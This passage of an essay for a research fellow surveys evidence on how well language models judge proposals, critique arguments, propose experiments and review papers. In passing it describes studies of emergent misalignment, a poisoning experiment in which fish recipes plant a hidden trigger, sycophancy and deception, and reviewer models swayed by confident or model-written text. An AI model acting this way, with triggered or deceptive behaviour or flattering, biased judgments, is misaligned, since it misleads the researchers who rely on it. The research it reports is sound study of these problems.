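Citations are also a doubtful goal for alignment research. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers gather few citations at first. And a paper can gather many because it offers a convenient dataset or appears when its topic is fashionable. Neither is evidence of whether the fellow's project would make a future model safer.

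### When a model can try its ideas out

Another study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, seems to point the opposite way. In it, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten known problems in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score from several public benchmarks. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours and see what the other agents had found.

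For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Each had already written a paper on one of the ten problems and had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. The team also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

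Chen and colleagues caution that the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and that the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the safety scores and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. This may reflect the difficulty of getting a training method right the first time as much as the researchers' taste.

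Both findings can hold because the agents did not need to know in advance which idea was good. They could propose 150 mediocre ideas, test them all and keep the best one. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take about three days of GPU time, whereas 150 four-month fellowship projects would take 50 years. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it, and differed mainly in the refinements.

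Before the agents started, people had also decided that these ten problems mattered and that these benchmarks measured them well enough, which is the choice that most resembles the fellow's. The paper's conclusions are limited to problems with such measures.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests more directly how much a score helps. In its eight machine learning tasks, a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries them out. Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency by how much computing time the model needs to match a human expert's best attempt. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The older Opus 5, which was near chance on TASTE, roughly matched the experts on a subset of four tasks, at 1.12 times their efficiency. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the running scores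 on those four tasks, Opus 5's efficiency fell to 0.54 times that of the experts, who still had their scores. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if much of the models' strength comes from reacting to measurements. Jaffe and Sherburn also say that *TasteVal* does not measure how well models choose problems worth solving.

This suggests that the fellow should look for a quick test before asking a model for a verdict. If a few days of work could show whether session records help an attacker at all, a model may be very good at designing and running that pilot, but it would be much less reliable at judging whether the answer is worth four months of her time. It is still uncertain how well skill at measurable research carries over to research that people can't easily check, as one of the TASTE team said in the LessWrong discussion.

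### What to do when the model disagrees

A model that is right 60% of the time can still be useful, depending on who uses it. Suppose an experienced researcher picks the better of two proposals 77% of the time and the model does so 60% of the time. Suppose also that the answer key is correct and that the two make mistakes independently, so the model is equally likely to be wrong about a pair whether or not the researcher is.

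Over 100 pairs, she is right and the model wrong in about 31 (0.77 × 0.40), and the reverse happens in about 14 (0.23 × 0.60). They therefore disagree in 45 pairs, and she is right in 69% of those. When they agree, they are right 83% of the time. In general, if she is right with probability *p* and the model with probability *q*, her chance of being right when they disagree is *p*(1 − *q*) divided by *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. By the same formula, a novice who is right 55% of the time would be right in about 45% of disagreements with this model.

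| | Researcher right 77% of the time | Novice right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance her choice is right if the model agrees | 83% | 65% |
| Chance her choice is right if the model disagrees | 69% | 45% |

The experienced researcher should keep her own choice whether or not the model agrees. The model's opinion should only affect how confident she is and perhaps whether she spends another hour on the decision. The novice would do better to switch whenever the model disagrees, which raises her accuracy from 55% to 60%.

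These numbers depend heavily on the model's true accuracy. If it is 50%, at the edge of Fable 5's margin of error, the model's disagreement gives the researcher no information and her accuracy stays at 77%, while a novice who defers to the model drops from 55% to 50%. If it is 70%, the researcher's chance of being right when they disagree falls to 59%, and the novice gains 15 points by deferring. Few novices know their own accuracy well enough to tell whether deferring would help them.

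It is also generous to assume that the model and the researcher make independent mistakes. If both learned from the same papers, they may well fall for the same fashionable idea, which would make their agreement less reliable than it seems. Suppose they are both wrong in 13 pairs out of 100, instead of the nine expected if their mistakes were independent. Even if their individual accuracies stay the same, she is right 79% of the time when they agree, down from 83%.

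A novice who defers to the model gains five points but misses a chance to learn. She and the model disagree on about 49 pairs in 100, and if she defers on all of them, she gets 27 right instead of 22. Working out who is right on those pairs would teach her the most, but if she asks the model before making her own choice, she won't know which pairs they are.

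## Do models raise the objections and controls that matter?

A specific objection is more useful to the fellow than a verdict on which of two proposals is better, because she can check the objection, answer it or change her plan. A good opponent in empirical research needs to find the weak point of an argument and name the experiment that would rule out a rival explanation.

The early work on emergent misalignment shows how a control starts with an objection. Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions. A sceptic could object that training on any code might do this, or that the training had simply removed the model's safeguards. To answer the first objection, the researchers ran a control, an experiment that keeps everything the same except the suspected cause. They trained another copy on secure code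 written for nearly identical prompts, and it showed no misalignment. To answer the second, they showed that the misaligned model still refused harmful requests.

### Grading an objection

Most arguments about alignment can't be checked against a known answer. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) try to get around this by grading arguments rather than their conclusions. For example, two philosophers may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, but both can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness doesn't apply to someone who defends it only for finite cases.

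The dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), consists of position texts, each defending some view, and critiques of those texts. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Experts gave each critique an overall rating from 0 to 1 and rated it on six narrower scales.

| Scale | What the expert estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
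| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it is empty or irrelevant |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose someone's position is that X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and either one would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. If X were false, that would fall to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique aimed only at X has a centrality of one third. If the critique halves the probability of X, its strength is one half and the product is one sixth. Raters often can't tell whether a critique succeeds against a minor claim or fails against a major one, so Cooper and colleagues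 compare only the products.

The rubric scores correctness separately because a critique can be entirely true without weakening the argument. "The experiment covers only one coding task" is true of the control proposal, but its author obviously knew that. The rubric labels such points "priced in" and gives them little or no credit. A complaint that a text "does not justify its claims" scores zero unless the critic names the claims, and an appeal to what most experts think also scores zero.

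One rule suits research proposals especially well. If a position describes an experiment with a loophole, an easy fix doesn't reduce the strength of a critique that finds the loophole. The objection that the attacker in the control proposal gets all the session records at once could still score well, even though the fellow can fix the problem by changing the procedure. This suits the fellow, who would much rather hear about the problem before she starts.

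The 2025 paper on LMCA describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and models wrote about half of the critiques. The version the team used in August 2026 has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't prove a moral conclusion. One position text in LMCA gives a supposed counterexample. Its first premise is that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The first premise is about what somebody believes and the second is about how reliable she is, so both seem purely factual.

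One critique in the dataset is that the argument is valid but doesn't bridge the is-ought gap, because its first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9 and called it excellent.

The critique fails because the first premise only reports a belief. "Bertie believes that the moon is hollow" contains the words "the moon is hollow" but makes no claim about the moon. Similarly, someone who thinks Bertie has no duty to marry anyone can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes he does. The premise uses "ought" only to describe what she believes, so it is still a factual claim.

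The moral claim is in the second premise. If all her beliefs are true, and some of them are about what people ought to do, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. That is a moral principle, even though it looks like a statement about her accuracy. Another critique in the dataset makes exactly this point, and the same three experts rated it 0.95, 1 and 1. The two critiques open with the same sentence and differ only in which premise they criticize.

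Opus 4's written reasoning came close to the right answer. It correctly identified the first premise as grammatically a description of a belief, but concluded that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim anyway. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Including worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors. Opus 4 is now an old model, and this was one of its largest mistakes on the dataset, but the mistake is still instructive because a beginner could easily make it too. The critique is short and confident, and the trick it alleges is the right kind to look for, so a beginner who had made the same mistake and asked the model for a second opinion would have become more confident in it.

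### How close models come to the experts

In 2025, the best judge was GPT-5. Emery Cooper, who rated almost the whole dataset, and Caspar Oesterheld both rated 209 of the critiques. On a measure that combines the different scales, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. The team's best guess was that developers had trained such reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it did not carry over to judging critiques.

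Four to six of the experts rated a test set of 52 critiques separately, then spent seven or eight hours discussing the results. Most of the big differences came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail, and discussion brought all but three of them within 0.3. The experts still found it hard to judge whether a position text had already taken an objection into account. One text calls for the state to mix ethnic groups across districts, by relocation if necessary, and a critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live. The experts' overall ratings of that critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The method needs experts to agree on a critique's strength even when they disagree about its conclusion, and they did so closely for one critique on which they held opposite views.

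Before that discussion, Cooper also rechecked most of her own ratings, with the best models' judgments available for comparison. Her average distance from the group's final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077, though her own ratings are part of that final average. The models seemed to her to help little compared with looking again. This is one person's impression of models from 2025, but it suggests that some of the improvement people credit to a model may come from taking a second look.

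*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines the larger LMCA with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. Its score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Another 20% comes from a consistency test, which checks for contradictions such as giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, many about agents that face accurate predictions of their own behaviour. Guessing would get 40% of these questions right, according to Epoch AI, and Fable 5 gets 98%.

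A score of zero on the whole index corresponds to guessing. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, give or take about two points. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues think even an ideal judge would get only about 85 on LMCA, which puts the ceiling for the index at roughly 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off, and the team loosely expected models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling about a year later. The team adds new models to the index's website, and if the trend has held, one has probably passed 73.6.

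The LMCA part of the index may make models look somewhat better than they are. Critiques by models tend to be weak and long critiques by the team are almost always strong, so a judge could score respectably just by recognising who wrote each critique, as the 2025 paper concedes.

The index also covers only how well models judge critiques, while a researcher who asks a model what is wrong with her idea needs it to write one. The team can measure this by having one model write a new critique and another rate it after seeing the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same text. These ratings are fairly accurate, but the team has not yet added them to the index. In the earlier dataset, raters noticed that models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, then showed that they had not understood it. But Cooper and colleagues chose many of the model-written critiques in that dataset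 because they had fooled or divided the best model judges, so they aren't a fair sample of what a model writes when asked.

### Hiding a paper's experiments

Published papers can serve as a rough answer key for judging the experiments a model proposes. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) gave models the methods section of a paper and asked for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether the result depends on it. They also gave models full papers and asked which ablations were missing. The best system found 45% of the original ablations on average, below human level.

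In July 2026, two researchers posted a similar test on LessWrong that used alignment papers. They had Claude Opus 4.8 break each of four recent papers into separate claims, keep the main one and delete the rest, along with any mention of them in the abstract, introduction or appendix. Seven models then read what was left and proposed the missing experiments, up to 64 at a time. Each proposal had to state what to change, what to measure and what the result would establish.

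Opus 4.8 also marked the proposals. A proposal counted only if it changed the same thing as a hidden experiment, at the same level of detail, and used a comparable measurement. It did not have to predict the result correctly. The researchers ran every model four times on each paper.

| Paper | Hidden experiments | Fable 5, average | Best single model, average | All models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
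| Model Spec Midtraining (training on a written set of values) | 8 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Prefill Awareness (noticing that someone else wrote part of one's answer) | 12 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment Pretraining (shaping alignment through early training data) | 9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment (bad behaviour that appears only after a cue) | 7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last column shows much better results than a researcher would get in practice, because it pools 1,792 proposals for one paper (seven models, four runs each, 64 proposals a run). A researcher who asks one model for a handful of ideas will do far worse. On the first paper, Fable 5 recovered an average of 0.2 hidden experiments with four proposals and 4.2 with 64. Asking for a long list helps, but the researcher then has to read 64 proposals and pick out the few worth running.

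Stronger models had no clear advantage. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and older model, matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers with 64 proposals, although scores varied considerably between runs. Scores depended more on the paper than on the model. Experiments that probe why an effect happens were especially hard to recover, and two of the eight in these papers never appeared in any model's list.

The paper with the worst score shows what the models missed. Its main experiment trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous recipes for fish. The resulting models looked fine on the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. Between them, the seven test models proposed varying the share of poisonous recipes and checking whether more safety training would remove the problem, both of which were already in the paper.

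The other five hidden experiments concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to behave badly to the training prompts. The aim is for the model to associate the bad behaviour with that instruction instead of learning it in general. The paper found that the technique seems to work on standard tests but fails when a cue from the training data appears. None of the seven models made the connection to inoculation prompting. Even after the researchers revealed one of the inoculation experiments, three of the strongest models proposed the most obvious next experiment in only about a quarter of runs, and never found two of the deeper ones.

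### What the recovery score leaves out

The models had other good ideas for that paper. GPT-5.5 suggested making the fish recipes safe and the others poisonous, to find out whether there was anything special about fish. Opus 4.8 suggested cues at increasing distances from the original, from fish to the sea to broader topics, to see whether the trigger was a few exact words or a general subject. Sonnet 4.6 suggested checking whether a tester who knew nothing about the training data could find the trigger. None of these earned credit, because the researchers hadn't run them.

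The first two look more like controls than the inoculation experiments do, because they test what the main result means, while the inoculation experiments extend it to a technique that interested the authors. So a score of 2 out of 7 is weak evidence that models can't think of the controls a claim needs, and stronger evidence that they don't see where an experienced alignment researcher would take a finding next. But the score is too generous in one way, because it doesn't penalize the model for the 60 or so proposals that match nothing, and a researcher would have to read them all.

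A commenter who was building a similar benchmark found an error in the post. It said that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised one of the four papers, but Haiku came out two months before the paper did. One of the test's designers conceded the mistake. The designers had asked each model whether it recognised the paper, and the weaker models had apparently said yes to something they had never seen, so Haiku and Sonnet were left out of the combined score for that paper. He then asked models to name each paper's authors from its title, and no model could name any for this one. The commenter replied that what matters is how much of the paper a model remembers, and suggested giving it the title and author list and asking it to recall as many details as it can. Both sides doubted that memory explained the results.

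The commenter was more worried that there were only four papers and few runs of each model, and that better prompting might have brought out better ideas. The designer did not offer a larger sample in reply. The run that revealed an inoculation experiment is relevant to the second worry, because revealing it gave a strong hint and helped only a little. The commenter also doubted that most papers divide neatly into a main claim and supporting experiments, and preferred to test models on experiments that a core claim requires. The designer partly agreed and suggested hiding experiments at random instead. The number of claims also depends on which model divides the papers, since GPT-5.5 split the same papers into 1.2 to 1.5 times as many claims as Opus 4.8 did.

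Running the proposed experiments, when they are cheap enough, would avoid some of these problems. *rTaste* (2026) includes a task in which a model reads a paper and lists ten small follow-up experiments. It also includes a stage in which an AI engineer runs registered experiments without changing the hypothesis or the controls. Once an experiment has a result, we can ask whether it taught anyone something, whether or not the original authors thought of it.

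Zhong and colleagues found the same gap between a sensible direction and a particular experiment on a larger scale. Models take up the same tasks and methods as a research community but rarely arrive at the concrete plans its members go on to pursue. Giving the models more background on the field, or collecting more proposals, did not substantially close the gap. But models are improving quickly at designing experiments when they can see the results and try again. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' efficiency at this has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The hidden-experiment test gave no such feedback, but at that pace its July scores may already be out of date.

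### Why a good judge of arguments can be a poor judge of proposals

Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index with 73.6 but got 51% on TASTE, the test of choosing between research proposals. The two scores use different units but can be roughly compared. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the other two parts add at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least (73.6 − 40) ÷ 0.6, or 56, on LMCA. If ratings followed a bell curve, a judge whose correlation with the experts is *r* would put a random pair of critiques in the experts' order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. For a correlation of 0.56, that is 69%. This figure is approximate because real ratings bunch up near zero. TASTE should be the easier test in one way, because it leaves out close calls.

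Part of the gap may be noise. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so Opus 5's true accuracy could be around 60%. LMCA also contains stylistic clues that TASTE mostly lacks, since one model wrote all the TASTE proposals and polished them the same way.

There is probably also a real difference between the two cases. A reader can judge the critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument just by reading both carefully. The fellow judging the control proposal has to estimate whether attackers can exploit response times, how long control systems will keep their present design, and what other teams have already tried, mostly from information that isn't in the text.

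LMCA raters can also take a position's aims as given. They judge how much a critique damages the argument and never have to judge whether the argument was worth making, but choosing a project depends on that second kind of judgment. The prompt injection proposal described at the start might survive every objection to its logic and still be a poor use of four months, because everyone can guess that the scores will drop. If both proposals have serious faults, listing them correctly doesn't settle which faults matter less.

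The hidden experiments fall somewhere in between. A control often follows from the claim itself, so a careful reader can work it out from the text. Linking poisonous fish recipes to inoculation prompting requires knowing about other work in the field and having a view on which of its methods deserve suspicion. Training a model to do better on one of these tests may not help much with the others. One member of the Baig team wrote on LessWrong that if progress on one hard-to-check research benchmark carried over easily to the rest, models would probably be much stronger already.

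## How good are model reviews of a draft paper?

By the time the fellow has a draft, she has made most of the major decisions and run the control experiment. She now needs a reader to tell her which claims go further than the results, which calculations are wrong and what a sceptic would ask for. Peer reviewers do this, and journals and conferences have published thousands of their reviews, so there is much more evidence about how well models review papers than about how well they judge proposals.

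### Two early studies

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 review about 4,800 papers from Nature-family journals and the machine learning conference ICLR, then counted how many of its criticisms matched those of the human reviewers. For the journals, 31% of GPT-4's criticisms matched a given reviewer's, compared with 29% between two human reviewers. For ICLR, the figures were 39% and 35%. To test whether generic criticisms explained the overlap, the team also compared GPT-4's reviews with human reviews of different papers, and the overlap for the journals fell to 0.4%. In a separate survey, 57% of 308 researchers found GPT-4's feedback on their own papers helpful or very helpful.

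GPT-4 and human reviewers stressed different things. On ICLR papers, GPT-4 commented on novelty less than a tenth as often as the human reviewers did, and asked for more datasets about twice as often. Human reviewers asked for ablations almost seven times as often as GPT-4. A beginner could therefore have concluded from GPT-4's review that her experiment needed to be bigger when it needed a control.

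Much of this is now out of date. GPT-4 read only the first 6,500 tokens of each paper, about half the length of an average Nature-family paper. It couldn't see the figures, and it wrote its review in one pass. Counting the comments that a model and a reviewer share is also a weak test, because both can make the same mistake.

The next large study gave feedback to reviewers instead of authors. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial on reviews for ICLR 2025. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each selected review and commented on passages that were vague or unprofessional and on questions the paper already answered. The team designed it not to add criticisms of its own. For example, one reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open models. The feedback cited a table of Llama 2 results as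 a possible answer, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, though the team had picked those cases from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions. The feedback had no significant effect on how many papers the conference accepted.

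This is closer to sparring than most model reviewing, because the reviewer had already written down her opinion and the model's feedback prompted her to make it specific. But Thakkar and colleagues followed only one round of reviewing, so we don't know whether anyone wrote a better first draft the next time. Within a year, one conference had a model writing whole reviews.

### Grading one criticism at a time

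Agreement with human reviewers is a poor standard for model reviews if the humans don't agree with each other. When the NeurIPS conference sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore had experts grade the criticisms directly. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the original human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reviewed the same early version of each manuscript. The models were agents that could open the supplementary files and submitted code, run programs and search the web. Each model could raise at most five criticisms per paper.

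The rating had three steps. A scientist from the paper's subfield first decided whether the criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If so, the scientist rated its significance from 0 (better left out) to 2 (fixing it would meaningfully improve the paper), with 1 for marginal matters such as typos. If it scored at least 1, the scientist decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Suppose a reviewer complains that the fellow's draft never reports how many attacks she ran. If the number is in an appendix, the criticism fails at the first step. If it is missing, the scientist rates how much the omission matters.

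The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, had the top significance rating and had enough evidence. The top-rated human is the human reviewer the scientist thought best for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
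| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer overall, by 60.0% to 48.2%, and the other two models were not statistically distinguishable from that reviewer. All three models were wrong more often than the reviewer, though. About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% of the reviewer's. GPT-5.2 still came out ahead because its correct criticisms tended to be more important and better supported.

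The comparison favours the models in some ways. Human reviewers made about nine points each, often including small requests that lower their percentage. In absolute numbers, the scientists gave full marks to about twice as many criticisms from the top-rated humans as from GPT-5.2. Kim and colleagues regard the five-point limit as a stricter test for the models, but it also lets a model leave out its weakest points. The prompt told the models to support each point with quotations, which human reviewers don't routinely do. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 49% of papers, which is still impressive against the best of a Nature journal's own reviewers.

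About 26% of the models' criticisms did not appear in any human review of the paper. Of these, 82% were correct. They were good on all three counts 48% of the time, compared with 55% for criticisms that a human had also raised. They weren't necessarily obscure, since one human reviewer typically missed about three quarters of the points another raised.

### Where the model reviewers go wrong

The scientists also wrote comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted the complaints about the models into 16 kinds. The most common, with 54 of 260 comments, was that a model lacked knowledge of the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but said that researchers at CERN keep them internal and nobody expects them in a paper. Another 46 comments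 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

A further 37 complaints were about models reporting that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, and the expert replied with the line numbers where the paper corrects for it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to memory. An agent that reads many long files has to summarise them as it goes, and the summary can leave out the relevant passage. Other complaints were that the three models repeated each other's points and that some reviews were long but didn't ask for a specific change.

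The fellow can deal with the missing-passage error in a minute because she knows what is in her paper. An unreasonable demand is harder for her to spot. It describes a real gap and sounds conscientious, and she is too new to the field to know that nobody else would make it, so she might spend two weeks trying to meet it.

The scientists mostly praised the models for diligence, especially in checking statistics and reading the submitted code. For a paper on modeling electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two formulations the team had used. The expert admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long. The fellow's result depends on her attack code, so checking that code may be the most useful thing a model can do for her draft.

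All three models now have successors. Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test, and on it Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as the older Opus 4.5. But the automatic judge seems lenient, so its scores are hard to interpret. It passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists had given full marks to 60%.

### A model review for every paper at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large conference to use model-written reviews officially. In autumn 2025, AAAI-26, a general AI conference, gave all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review one review from a model alongside at least two from people. The conference clearly labelled the model's review, which contained no score or recommendation.

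The system used GPT-5 to assess each paper in five separate stages, covering whether the evidence supported the paper's story, how clear the presentation was, whether the experiments were adequate, whether the mathematics and algorithms were correct, and how significant the work was compared with earlier publications. The model could run code while checking experiments and correctness, and search the web while judging significance. It then drafted a review, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Reviewing the whole conference took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

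Biswas and colleagues tested whether the stages helped by having a model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 published papers. GPT-5 found 43% of them with a single prompt, while the full system found 64%. Pasting in a draft and asking for a review is closer to the single prompt, so it will probably miss many errors that the same model could find.

The full system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and experimental evaluation (75%) and worst on significance (45%). The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of the significance errors, so the final review left out some errors that the system had already found.

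Authors, reviewers and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses, about 2,000 on model reviews and 3,800 on human ones. They rated their agreement with statements about each review from −2 to 2. Model reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest gaps in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49). Human reviews did better on the other three. Respondents thought model reviews more often exaggerated minor issues (0.38), made technical errors of their own (0.22) and gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

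Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the model had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact.

The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, and everyone knew which review was the model's. Most respondents said they had expected the model reviews to be useful. Authors were also more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps because the model's reviews came without scores and authors couldn't blame them for a rejection. And an author who doesn't recognise a bad suggestion will count it as useful, which is a particular problem when judging how well these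 reviews serve beginners.

### Confident wording and model-written text

Model reviewers also react to wording that has little to do with the research. For *Style over Substance?* (October 2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in several ways. One pair of versions differed in how confident the wording was, and another in whether the English had features typical of native or non-native writers. Claude was told to keep the scientific content unchanged, and the team's checks suggest it mostly did. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

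All six models gave the higher score to the confident version of a paper more often than to the cautious one. The ratio ranged from 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers, the cautious version higher for 6%, and both versions the same for the rest. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5 out of 10, it would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their cautious one. Whether the English was native or non-native made little difference.

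Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions had about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six models scored them below the originals. Only two models scored the confident versions above the originals. A hedged claim is weaker, but the evidence behind it is the same, and a paper shouldn't lose marks for claiming no more than its evidence supports.

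Suppose the fellow's draft says that session records may help attackers, at least on this coding task. She asks the model for a score, changes the sentence to say that session records help attackers, and asks again. If the score goes up, she has learned to remove a qualification that her mentor would want her to keep.

The increase may also be noise. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same paper repeatedly, the scores typically varied by about half a point for four of the models and by more than a point for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a small gain after one revision is weak evidence that the paper improved.

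Models may also favour text that a model wrote. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025, later updated with newer models), DeepSeek models wrote papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions. They ran no experiments and made up the results, but the team capped the improvements at those in the matching human papers. Three other reviewers, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each gave the model-written papers higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10.

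The team then showed 13 people with graduate training in computer science the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the model-written paper, without revealing who had written what. These readers preferred the human paper in 57% of judgments and the model's in 33%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, we can't tell how people would have judged typical pairs.

Polishing had a similar effect. When a model reworded 40% of the text of human papers while keeping the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. If the fellow has used a model to tidy up her prose, another model's review may be slightly too favorable. This effect is separate from flattery, since the reviewing model was not responding to an author.

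### Finding flaws and ranking them

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best system caught about 72% of planted errors. Different models often commented on different paragraphs, so combining their reviews caught more errors. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the field, even a single model rarely found the same error across repeated runs. Asking for several reviews is therefore worthwhile, but it gives the fellow a longer list of criticisms, and the fellow still has to decide which ones matter.

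There is less evidence on how well models make that decision, and tests with planted errors can't provide much of it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers errors with a definite location, such as a wrong number or a citation that doesn't support the sentence, and warns against treating the results as a measure of overall review quality. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors, argues that models can't yet weigh the balance of evidence on a topic as an expert would.

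Two other benchmarks address the question more directly, with mixed results. In *PRISM* (2026), every reviewer, human or model, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for putting major issues first, which is too close to the maximum to show who does it better. Most of the models were worse than humans at finding critical flaws.

*GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) collected the points that several human reviewers had raised about a paper and that its authors had accepted and offered to act on. Only about 13% of the criticisms by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash matched one of these. This is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem, because *GOODPOINT* drew five criticisms at random from each review, so a model got no credit for putting its most important ones first. Authors also have a reason to agree with reviewers who are about to decide on their paper.

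In the Nature-family study, the models' correct criticisms were more significant on average than those of the top-rated human, which seems to contradict the idea that models are bad at ranking. I think the five-point limit explains much of this. A model that has to stop at five can often pick out weighty points, while the AAAI system produced long reviews that gave too much space to small ones. So the fellow should probably ask for the five most serious problems instead of a full review. Even with the limit, though, the models misjudged importance because they didn't know the field's norms. Experts find importance difficult too. Two scientists agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but gave the same significance rating only 60% of the time.

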